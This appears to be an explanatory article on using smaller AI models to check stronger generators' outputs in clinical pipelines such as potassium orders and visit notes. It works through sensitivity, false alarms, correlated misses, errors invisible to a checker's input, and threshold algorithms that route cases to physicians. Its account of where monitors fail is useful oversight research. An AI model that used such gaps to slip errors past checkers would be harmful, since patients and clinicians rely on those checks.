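# Weaker AI models checking stronger ones in clinical pipelines

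## What a checker does in a clinical AI pipeline

Large language models now draft clinical notes, answer patients' questions and prepare orders for drugs and tests inside electronic health records. Their drafts contain mistakes, and one common safeguard is a second model that checks each draft for errors before a clinician or patient receives it. The model that writes the draft is called the generator, and the second model is called the checker or verifier, or a judge when it grades the draft against written criteria. Developers often want the checker to be smaller and cheaper than the generator, but it is not obvious that a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes.

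*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated record system. In one type of task, the agent must look up a patient's latest potassium level and order a replacement dose if the level is low. The goal is 3.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), and the dose is 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below it. If the patient's level is 3.1, the agent, acting as the generator, finds that value in the record, works out a shortfall of 0.4 and drafts an order for 40 mEq. A smaller model, the checker, then receives the physician's request, the draft order and perhaps the log of the generator's queries. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, usually with a short reason. If the verdict is safe, the order joins a queue for a physician to read and sign. Jiang and colleagues describe agents that queue orders for signature in this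 way; the checker is an extra step between the agent and the queue.

Mistakes can enter at any point. The generator might open the wrong patient's chart, rely on an old result, or misplace a decimal point and order 400 mEq. It might also follow the rule exactly and still produce a poor order, because the rule uses only one number. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes a test case about a patient with a potassium of 5.2, which is above the normal range. The patient is taking spironolactone, which makes the body retain potassium, and has received furosemide, which makes the body excrete it. The reference answer is to watch the level closely and reduce the spironolactone first. Both drugs matter just as much when a patient's potassium is low, but a checker that receives only the lab value and the dose cannot account for them.

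### What happens after the verdict

The simplest use of a checker's verdict is to block the draft. Blocking alone leaves the physician without a note, so developers usually add a further step. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari et al., 2026) describes a system built at the health-services company Optum that writes visit notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. A 4-billion-parameter model running on a single desktop-class machine generates the notes. The checker scores each note for factual support, completeness and structure, and looks separately for critical fabrications. Notes that meet every threshold go through, and the rest return to the generator with a list of the problems the checker found. After three failed rounds, the system discards the note and sends the encounter to a larger generator, GPT-4.1.

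The checker accepted 27% of the small model's first drafts, and revision raised the share accepted to 75% within three rounds, leaving 62 of 250 encounters for the larger model. These percentages are the checker's own verdicts, so they show that revision helped satisfy the checker, but they don't measure how many accepted notes a clinician would call correct. The checker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a hosted commercial model far stronger than the small model, so the study is evidence about a strong model checking a weaker one.

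When the generator produces several candidate orders, a checker can also rank them, with the most plausible first. The order-entry model in *One Score, Two Speeds* (2025) ranks a supplied list of candidates in this way. It cannot create, authorise or transmit an order, and a clinician still has to choose one. If every candidate is wrong, the top-ranked order will be wrong too.

Other systems send the doubtful parts to a person. *EviGen* (2026) describes a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter checker that reads a generated clinical rationale step by step and estimates the probability that each step contains one of five types of error. It flags the steps that fall below a threshold and labels each with the suspected error type. The flags are meant to direct a clinician's attention to the two or three sentences most likely to be wrong. Finally, developers can use the checker's verdicts as a training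 reward, so that the generator learns to produce output the checker accepts.

Most published work does not involve any of these live uses. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies of AI judges in healthcare. The judge only scored output for evaluation in 37 of them, was part of a multi-agent system in nine, and supplied training rewards in three. One of the 49 studies had reached production.

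The consequences of a checker's mistake depend on its role. A false alarm inside a revision loop usually leads to one more round of writing and checking, which took the Optum system a little over a minute. If the alarm goes to a physician instead, it takes up their attention, and physicians who receive many false alarms may stop reading them closely.

### Three error rates

Suppose the potassium pipeline drafts 1,000 orders and 10 of them are wrong. The checker flags 9 of the 10. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real errors that it flags, is 90%. It also flags 30 of the 990 correct orders, which gives a *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that it flags, of about 3%. The physician therefore receives 39 flags, of which 9 are real. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flags that point to a real error, is 23%. (One wrong order has also slipped through with a clean verdict;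 such misses make up the residual error.)

A checker's sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts it flags. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on how often the generator errs, so it falls as the generator improves. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six openly available models as checkers. Ghafouri took correct agent runs on MedAgentBench tasks, with extra potassium and magnesium orders added, and planted one known error in each of 416 copies, such as a tenfold dose, a wrong patient or a skipped lab test. The models judged the faulty copies and the correct originals separately. If 5% of real orders were faulty, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be genuine. If 1% were faulty, only 25% would be. The experiment had about two faulty runs for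 every correct one, so the share of flags that were right in the experiment would have made every judge look better than it would in practice.

A checker should be evaluated on both its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate, since one that flags every run has perfect sensitivity. Given the full log of each run, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss caught 96% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 14% of correct runs, while the 20-billion-parameter version caught 71% and raised false alarms on 1%. Which is better depends on what happens after a run is flagged. To compare checkers on one scale, Ghafouri measured how much more often each flags a faulty run than its correct twin. A score of 1 means the checker flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 means it flags both equally often.

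### What "weaker" can mean

A checker can be weaker than a generator in size, skill or information, and studies do not always distinguish between the three. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Skill is performance on the medical task itself, so a less skilled model would get the dose wrong more often given the same patient. The capability gap is the difference in skill between generator and checker. Information is what the checker receives about the case.

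A model's size is only a loose guide to its skill, because training on a narrow task can evidently make up for a large difference in size. *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes HuatuoGPT-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason through medical exam questions. The model correctly answered 73.5% of a standard set of US licensing-exam questions, against 72.7% for Qwen2.5, a general model of the same generation with nine times as many parameters.

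Medical training does not necessarily make a small model a good checker. Two of Ghafouri's judges were 27-billion-parameter models, one a medically tuned version of the other. The medical version separated faulty from correct runs less well (0.73 against 0.81) and missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which none of the other five judges missed. Nine cases is a small number, but a checker on the potassium pipeline is there to catch such overdoses.

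The information the judges received made the largest difference to their scores. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, none could tell faulty runs from correct ones, and on average they flagged more than half of the correct ones. The largest judge, at 120 billion parameters, scored −0.04 in this condition. The smallest, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored 0.67 when it received the full log, including the record system's replies to the agent's queries. The two conditions also used differently worded instructions, but wording changed scores by at most 0.10. Part of the result is true by construction, because if an agent skips a lab test and reports the same final answer, no judge can detect the omission from the answer alone. The result carries over to practice for the same reason, so a hospital that pays for a large checker but gives it only the finished order gains very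 little.

The log contains only the data the generator requested. If the generator never looked up the medication list, the spironolactone is in neither the draft nor the log, and a checker that relies on the log will miss the drug too. To catch the omission, the checker needs its own access to the chart.

In an exercise-prescription system called FITTER, the checker was stronger than the model it checked. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter generator that worked from each patient's diagnoses, medications, limitations and activity data. The checker, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, received the finished prescription and a list of safety constraints, but not the patient's record. It found no violation in 394 of 400 prescriptions, which showed only that they complied with the list.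 FITTER had already used the same list to repair its own output, so a hazard missing from the list would pass both steps unnoticed. Clinicians who reviewed 80 of the prescriptions endorsed 37 as written, asked for changes to 35 and rejected 8. Endorsement covers more than safety, so the two results do not measure the same thing.

Little research has examined whether judges make good use of patient context when they have it. None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review tested this.

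### Checking with and without the answer

Some checkers are given the correct answer, an advantage no checker on a ward can have. HuatuoGPT-o1 is the clearest case. Its training depended on a verifier that marked each attempt at an exam question true or false, and the developers later released a small verifier for other researchers. According to the model card for FreedomIntelligence's *medical_o1_verifier_3B*, this model of about 3 billion parameters takes two inputs, the response and the reference answer. The template does not include the exam question. In the card's example, the verifier checks whether the response "The answer is 25 percentage" matches the reference "25%".

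Checking whether two answers match is useful but harder than it looks, because medicine has many names for the same thing. When Chen and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand in each of their comparisons, simple text matching was right in only 70 to 75% of cases. GPT-4o, the verifier they used in training, was right in about 95%, and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model in over 90%. The last figure shows that a small model can recognise two descriptions of the same answer, but not that it can check medical reasoning nearly as well as a large one.

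It is sometimes less obvious that the checker has a reference. The verifier in *ReasonMed* (2025) assesses a whole chain of reasoning, including its clinical facts, but the review isn't independent because the prompt contains the correct answer. The judge in *CAREAgent* (2026) compares a generated list of clinical orders with a list of standard orders, and may accept a therapeutically equivalent drug as a match. In the potassium example, that judge would be given the 40 mEq order at the start.

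A reference-free check is made without the correct answer, and it is the only kind available for a patient whose treatment nobody has yet decided. The checker can still be given evidence to consult. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that receive clinical guidelines, drug references or extracts from the patient's record. The Optum checker splits each note into individual claims and tests each one against the visit transcript. Working out from such evidence whether the draft is right still takes skill, and accuracy figures from checkers that are given the correct answer are a poor measure of that skill.

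### Why organisations want smaller checkers

Cost is the best-documented reason to use a weaker model as the checker. Checking can cost much more than writing, because one draft may need many checks, and each must process the source material again. In the Optum system, every round took at least twelve calls to the checker. Over 250 notes with GPT-4.1 as the only generator, checking accounted for $26.78 of the $29.28 total. Fatehi and colleagues calculated that a cheaper checker from the same model family would cut total spending by 30 to 61%. Switching to the small local generator, with GPT-4.1 as the fallback, raised the total to $51.04 because the extra rounds of revision needed more checking. HuatuoGPT-o1 was also released with a small verifier, because repeating the work with GPT-4o would have been expensive.

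A small checker is not necessarily faster than a large one. It needs less computation for each word, but the hardware matters as much. At Optum, the 4-billion-parameter generator took a median of 81 seconds per round on a local machine, while the much larger hosted model took 58 seconds. A hospital that moves its checker onto its own modest hardware could see the same slowdown.

Privacy rules can determine the choice of checker regardless of price. FITTER's developers chose a 9-billion-parameter generator partly because it could run inside the secure environment that holds the patient data. Participant-level records may not leave that environment, so any checker that needs them must run there too. The Optum system wrote its notes locally, but its checker was a hosted model, so the transcripts still left the machine for scoring. An organisation under such rules can send a strong outside model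 a stripped-down version of the case, or run a smaller model on site and give it the full record. Ghafouri's results support the second option, at least for errors that are visible only in the record. It is less clear how small the on-site model can be. Fatehi and colleagues never ran their system with a weaker judge, and they leave open how weak a judge could be and still tell good notes from bad.

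## What probability says about a weaker checker

How weak a checker can be and still help is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the generator's error rate, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. Of all the drafts, a share *es* are wrong and flagged, a share *e*(1 − *s*) are wrong and passed, and a share (1 − *e*)*f* are correct but flagged anyway. Two formulas follow:

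positive predictive value = es / [es + (1 − e)f]

residual error = e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts and gets 50 of them wrong. The checker finds 70% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct drafts. The developers then switch to a stronger generator that gets 10 drafts wrong, but its errors are subtler and the same checker finds 40% of them.

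| Per 1,000 drafts | Generator with 5% errors | Generator with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 35 | 4 |
| Errors passed | 15 | 6 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 4% |
| Residual error | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Patients are better off with the stronger generator because 6 errors get past the checker instead of 15. But the checker contributes much less. A physician who reads every flag reads about 4 flags for each error found with the weaker generator, and about 26 with the stronger one.

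That change happens mostly because errors are rarer, and partly because they are subtler. If the checker still found 70% of the stronger generator's errors, 7 of its 106 flags would be right, or just under 7%. The idea that errors get subtler is an assumption here, although *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes something similar, that stronger models make "deeper" errors that they correct less readily.

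A flag multiplies the odds that a draft is wrong by *s*/*f*, the checker's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. If 1% of drafts are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 99, so *s*/*f* must reach 99 before half of the flags are right. Better sensitivity alone can't achieve this. If a checker caught every error but still had a 10% false-alarm rate, only 9% of its flags would be right. At 40% sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% for half of the flags to be right.

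In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 proofread 1,000 radiology reports written by people. Most of its flags were false alarms. It flagged 191 reports, and specialists confirmed an error in 12 (6.3%). The researchers then used a small model to remove irrelevant parts of each report and had o3 re-examine every suspected error in a separate step. This version flagged 88 reports, and 14 had real errors (15.9%). Specialists read only the flagged reports, so the sensitivity of either version is unknown, but re-examining flags evidently removed many false alarms without losing any of the errors already found.

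Small checkers can do much worse. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on spotting fabricated references in scientific papers. Several small open models flagged more than 95% of all references, real or not, so a flag was almost no evidence that a reference was fabricated. Among the tools developed independently of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 16% of its flags would be correct. It also missed more than half of the fabrications.

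Clinicians may not expect such low figures. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) asked 30 physicians to work out the positive predictive value of medical tests from percentages, and 93% got a question about coronavirus testing wrong. Earlier research found that people do better with counts, so vendors have good reason to report "4 of 103 flags were right" instead of a sensitivity and a specificity.

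### When automatic revision does harm

In many pipelines a flag sends the draft back for rewriting with no physician involved. Let *r* be the share of flagged errors that the rewrite repairs, and *h* the share of wrongly flagged drafts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

change = e·s·r − (1 − e)·f·h

Revision does net harm when it spoils more drafts than it repairs. With the 1% generator, the checker flags 4 wrong drafts and 99 correct ones. If the rewrite repairs half of the wrong drafts, spoiling 2 of the correct ones, about 2%, cancels the gain. With the 5% generator, the rewrite repairs 17.5 drafts on average, so it could spoil up to 18% of the wrongly flagged drafts before doing net harm. Both limits treat all errors as equally harmful. If a spoiled draft is twice as dangerous as an unrepaired one, the 2% limit becomes 1%.

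Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the same balance for models that revise their own answers, and two results show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B initially got only 17% of a set of arithmetic problems right. Revision spoiled 19% of those correct answers, but accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because there were so many errors to repair. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on yes-or-no reading questions. Revision spoiled only 5% of its correct answers and repaired 35% of its wrong ones, but accuracy fell because it spoiled 159 answers and repaired only 122.

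False alarms seem to cause much of this damage. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a materials-science test, self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better across five models. In 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was right. These models were checking their own answers, so a clinical pipeline with a separate checker could have quite different rates of repair and damage.

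Repeating the revision does not necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives accuracy after each round as the correct answers that survive plus the wrong ones that get repaired. If the chances of survival and repair stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards a fixed level wherever it starts. For a loop that repairs 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 0.5% of correct ones each round, that level is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.005), or 97.6%. Three rounds would raise one generator's accuracy from 95% to about 96.3%, but lower another's from 99% to about 98.3%. Upgrading the generator can therefore make a useful revision loop harmful, even if the loop itself doesn't change.

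### Adding a second checker

If one checker misses 20% of errors, a second one with the same miss rate seems to offer a cheap remedy. Should the two miss errors independently, both will miss the same error only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In general, if each misses a share *m*, the chance that both miss is

both miss = m² + φ·m(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two checkers always miss the same errors. At a correlation of 0.5 the answer is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the independent figure. Put another way, once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it 60% of the time instead of 20%.

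The second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker flags 10% of correct drafts and a flag from either one counts, independent checkers together flag 19% of correct drafts. With a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms, they flag 14.5%. Correlation therefore reduces both the false alarms the second checker adds and the extra errors it catches, but a developer who assumes independence will still expect the pair to miss far fewer errors than it does.

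Checkers can fail together without any contact or shared training, because some errors are harder to find. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and neither checker ever misses them, while each checker misses 40% of the rest, independently of the other. Each checker misses 20% of all errors, but both miss the same 8%, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a classic experiment of this kind with 48 AI-written programs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The failures clustered where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking the majority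 answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Adding checkers brings quickly diminishing returns. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *k* checkers with equal pairwise correlation φ are worth *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ] independent ones, and never more than 1/φ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated that ten judges were worth about 3.5.

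The generator and the checker can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges that mark a wrong answer as correct because they would have given the same one. Sensitivity therefore depends on the generator as well as the checker, and a figure measured on one generator's errors may not hold for another's. This problem is unlikely to fade as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as their capabilities grow.

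### Is checking easier than solving?

So far the checker's sensitivity has been assumed. The main reason to expect a weak checker to have high sensitivity is the idea that recognising a good answer takes less skill than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this to two older ideas: people recognise things more easily than they recall them, and computer scientists distinguish between finding a solution and checking one. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an hour to solve, but its solution takes a minute to check.

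*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that a generator must search a vast space of possible answers, while a checker looks at only one. Anyone with a reliable checker could also build a generator by proposing answers until one passes, so the two tasks differ in how much work the search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether that work is ever unavoidable for problems whose answers can be checked quickly. It concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it has little bearing on a single prescription.

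There must also be a test of correctness that takes less work than the search for an answer. Often there is, but not always. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes problems for which checking is fast but solving may not be, though it notes that whether verifying a proof is easier than producing one is formally an open question. It also shows that a fast verifier gives a fast solver if each problem has a single acceptable proof and only a few possible next steps at each point, because one can try every step and keep the one the verifier accepts. Checking can even be harder than solving when a question has many correct answers, as is often the case in treatment planning. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a generator then needs only one of those answers, whereas a checker must be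 able to tell any acceptable answer from a near miss.

The weaker model must also be able to carry out the test. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, and each graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is only mildly encouraging, because a grader that passed every step would have matched the share written correctly, and because the models were checking their own work, so there was no capability gap. For plain facts, *The Future of Facts* found that models are better at checking than generating only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training.

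Finally, the test must cover everything that makes an answer right. A Sudoku solution that passes the test is correct because the rules are complete, but a clinical check usually covers only part of what makes an answer right. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting answers with an approximate judgement raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any one of them is correct.

A dose lookup meets these conditions fairly well. In the potassium example, the checker only has to repeat the generator's arithmetic, so a weak model can do it mainly because the whole task is easy. An ordinary program could do it too. Checking saves more work when the generator has searched a long chart and cites the entry it used, because the checker has to read only that entry.

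An omitted test is harder to catch. Suppose the draft orders potassium but nobody has measured the patient's magnesium. Low magnesium can keep potassium low, yet every statement in the draft may be true. To notice the gap, the checker must work out what else a good clinician would have ordered, which is the same search the generator had to do. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a completeness blind spot, because a check can confirm what a model proposed but can't establish that the model missed nothing. Yin argues that open-ended tasks such as diagnosis never escape this limit, although parts of them can. If a hospital's protocol requires a magnesium level with every potassium order, finding the omission becomes a lookup again.

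Checking a contested diagnosis may be no easier than making one. For example, one specialist might treat a breathless patient with a mild fever and swollen legs for pneumonia, while another treats the same patient for heart failure. A weak checker can confirm that the temperature and X-ray findings in the draft match the chart, but those facts fit either diagnosis. To judge which diagnosis is right, it has to weigh the evidence again and reach its own conclusion.

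When a checker works out the case itself and compares answers, its false-alarm rate equals its error rate on the cases the generator got right, at least where there is one right answer. If it gets 10% of those cases wrong, it will flag 10% of the generator's correct diagnoses. Nearly all disagreements will then be the checker's mistakes if the generator errs 1% of the time.

### Errors that leave the input unchanged

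Even the most capable checker cannot detect an error if its input lacks the information needed to recognize it. Suppose two patients each have a potassium of 3.1 and an order for 40 mEq of potassium. The order is correct for the patient with healthy kidneys but may be dangerous for the one with advanced kidney failure, who cannot excrete potassium normally. A checker that receives only the lab value and the order has identical input in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

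A checker cannot tell a wrong draft from a correct one when both give it the same input. Its verdict depends only on that input and, if the model samples its words at random, on chance unrelated to the patient. The probability of a flag, *p*, is therefore the same in both cases. Now take any set of wrong drafts, each paired with a correct draft that gives the checker the same input. The average of *p* over the wrong drafts is the sensitivity, *s*, and the average over the correct drafts is the false-alarm rate, *f*, so *s* = *f*. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by *s*/*f* = 1, so it gives no information about whether the draft is wrong, and neither does a pass.

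The proof holds for a checker of any size or skill, and it explains why Ghafouri's judges could not separate faulty runs from correct ones when they saw only the final answer. It also caps overall sensitivity. If 30% of errors leave the checker's input unchanged, and the checker flags correct runs with the same input at its usual rate of 10%, it can catch at most 70% + 0.3 × 10% = 73% of all errors, even if it catches every error that does change its input.

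Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a similar limit for written reasoning. They divide missed errors into those that are not visible in the text and those that are visible but overlooked by the judge. A better judge can reduce only the second group. To reduce the first, they rewrote arguments so that every new claim carried an explicit justification. In a test on 95 proofs with planted errors, judges caught 91% of hidden assumptions in this form, compared with 63% when they judged the whole proof in the ordinary way. The two methods did not differ on arithmetic mistakes. Although rewriting can expose an assumption buried in the reasoning, it cannot reveal the second patient's kidney failure.

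### Combining a weak check with a strong one

A hospital can rely on a weak checker for some answers and have a physician review the rest. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study this kind of system in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A weak checker gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, and a policy then accepts the answer, rejects it or sends it for a strong check, which in a clinic would be a physician's review.

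If the scores are calibrated, so that answers scoring 0.9 are right 90% of the time, the best policy has two thresholds. Suppose that accepting a wrong order is as bad as 20 physician reviews, and rejecting a correct one is as bad as 4. At a score of 0.95, accepting has an expected loss of 20 × 0.05 = 1 review, the same as asking the physician. At 0.25, rejecting also has an expected loss of 4 × 0.25 = 1 review. The system should therefore accept above 0.95, reject below 0.25 and ask the physician in between.

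A checker's scores must be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1, as well as calibrated to reduce the number of reviews. If a generator is right 99% of the time, a checker that always outputs 0.99 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which orders are wrong.

Nobody can be sure that a checker will stay calibrated on new patients, so Kiyani and colleagues developed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that does not need calibration. The user chooses a limit α on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check, and a limit β on the share of correct answers that it rejects without one. The algorithm then works as follows:

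1. If the score lies between the two current thresholds, it asks for a strong check.
2. If the score lies outside them, it usually accepts or rejects at once, but with a small probability *q* it asks for a strong check anyway.
3. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, it adjusts the acceptance threshold. If the answer had scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/*q*, where η is a fixed step size. Otherwise it falls by ηα/*q*, with *q* equal to 1 for answers between the thresholds.
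4. Whenever a strong check finds a correct answer, it adjusts the rejection threshold in the corresponding way, using β.

The acceptance threshold's rises and falls balance when a share α of wrong answers score above it. Dividing by *q* corrects for the sampling, since a wrong answer found in a 10% random audit represents about ten that the system accepted unseen. Without the audits, a checker that began giving every order a high score would cut off the feedback that could reveal the problem.

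Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted without a strong check is at most α + Δ, where

Δ = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √[2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)] + log(4/δ)/(3Nq)

Here *q* is the lowest audit rate used, and *N* is the number of wrong answers so far. The same bound holds for rejections, with β in place of α and *N* counting correct answers. The bound requires no assumption about the patients, the generator or the checker. Even a checker that scored at random would satisfy it, but with both limits at 5%, about 90% of cases would go to the physician.

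Because *N* counts only wrong answers, the bound on acceptances tightens slowly for a good generator. With a 10% audit rate, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 1,000 wrong answers give a Δ of about 35 percentage points. A generator that is wrong 1% of the time needs 100,000 drafts to produce that many wrong answers. After a million drafts, Δ is still about 10 points. These are worst-case figures, and in the published experiments the error rates settled close to their targets.

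Those experiments used mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. On Sudoku, using strong checks at every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.3 strong checks per puzzle, and using the weak checker alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.9 strong checks. On the hardest mathematics problems, it saved fewer strong checks because the weak checker's scores were less decisive. It solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. A hospital whose weak checker struggles with difficult cases will probably also save less of its physicians' time on them.

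The guarantee treats the strong check as the truth, so an error that the physician would also miss does not count. It also holds only on average over all cases, because the thresholds depend on the score, not the patient. If 50 of 1,000 wrong orders are for dialysis patients, a 5% limit allows the system to accept all 50 without review, provided it catches the other 950. A hospital could run the algorithm separately for dialysis patients, but the bound would not be useful until enough wrong orders had accumulated in that group.

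## Experiments that pair checkers and generators of different strength

The example of 1,000 drafts assumed that a checker's sensitivity falls from 70% to 40% when developers switch to a stronger generator. Experiments, mostly on mathematics, suggest that sensitivity does fall and can fall more steeply than that. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of fifteen models check answers from all fifteen, which gave 225 pairings of generator and checker. Fourteen of the models were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o.

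The questions comprised 2,347 mathematics problems, from primary-school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level questions across 14 subjects, and 901 questions on logic and graduate-level science. Each generator answered every question 64 times, and the researchers measured its skill by the share it got right. They then drew eight of those answers per question, half of them wrong where possible. A checker received the question and the generator's full worked answer, but not the correct answer. It wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

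Zhou and colleagues used these verdicts to calculate each checker's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Strong generators err mostly on hard questions, so comparing sensitivity across all questions would mix the effects of generator strength and question difficulty. To avoid this, they compared sensitivity only on questions that every generator got wrong at least once.

On mathematics, the checker Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but is weaker at mathematics, solving about 40% of one band of hard problems where Qwen3-32B solved about 60%. The share of wrong answers rejected fell in much the same way with stronger generators in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker, including two that reason at length before answering. The false alarm rate changed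 much less. Most checkers accepted over 70% of correct answers from any generator, and close to 100% from the strongest ones.

With a fall this steep, more errors can get past the checker even when the generator improves. Suppose a generator gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong and the checker catches 68% of those errors, so 16 pass. If a new generator gets 25 wrong and the checker catches 17%, about 21 pass. At these catch rates, the new generator must make more than 61% fewer errors than the old one before patients are better off. The catch rates come from matched mathematics problems, so the calculation only illustrates what could happen in a clinic.

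### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues explain the fall with a problem that asks for the chance of an even sum when two people each pick one of the first six prime numbers at random. Only one of the six primes, 2, is even, so the sum is even if both people pick 2 or if neither does, and the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then counted an odd sum as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 but did the rest correctly, which gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, even though it had solved the same problem when checking Llama's answer.

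A single early mistake followed by sound reasoning leaves no contradiction for a checker to find. To see whether this was typical, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini examine 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing conclusions. These surface errors were less common in answers from stronger generators. The same problem could occur in a clinical note if the generator misread one drug name in the chart and then wrote a sensible plan for the wrong drug. A checker would need to compare the note with the chart to find the mistake.

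Faulty marking might account for part of the trend. If the answer key contains errors, a larger share of the answers marked wrong will be right when the generator is strong, and a checker that accepts those answers has made no mistake. The study used several marking methods to reduce the risk of misreading correct answers, but those methods can't correct errors in the answer key.

### When a stronger checker helps

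Harder problems mainly caused more false alarms, because the checkers often solved the problem themselves and got it wrong. In one case, GPT-4o rejected the correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false alarms contained a mistake in its own solution. Sensitivity showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that the two long-reasoning checkers caught more errors on easier problems.

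Better solvers were generally better checkers, but the size of their advantage depended on how hard the problems were. Zhou and colleagues measured checking by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 50%. On problems that models solved 40 to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own skill at solving. On mathematics problems that models solved 10 to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65%, probably because even the best checkers could not solve many of them. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points, so being able to solve a problem is evidently not enough to recognise a mistake in another model's answer.

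The researchers also used GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B to filter answers, keeping only those that the checker accepted. The two checkers' accuracy gains were closest on very easy problems, on very hard ones and when the generator was strong, but neither checker raised accuracy by more than about 10 points in these conditions. A hospital with a strong generator might therefore find a cheap checker nearly as good as an expensive one, mostly because neither would improve accuracy much.

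A strong model can be more useful as the checker than as the generator. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o alone got 95.2% right and used an average of 482 tokens (word fragments) per problem. When the small Qwen3-4B wrote the answers and GPT-4o checked them, accuracy was 95.4% and GPT-4o used 193 tokens. Checking added only 1.6 points to Qwen3-4B's accuracy, so the reduction in GPT-4o tokens depended on having a good small generator. Optum's note-writing system also uses a stronger model to check a weaker one's output.

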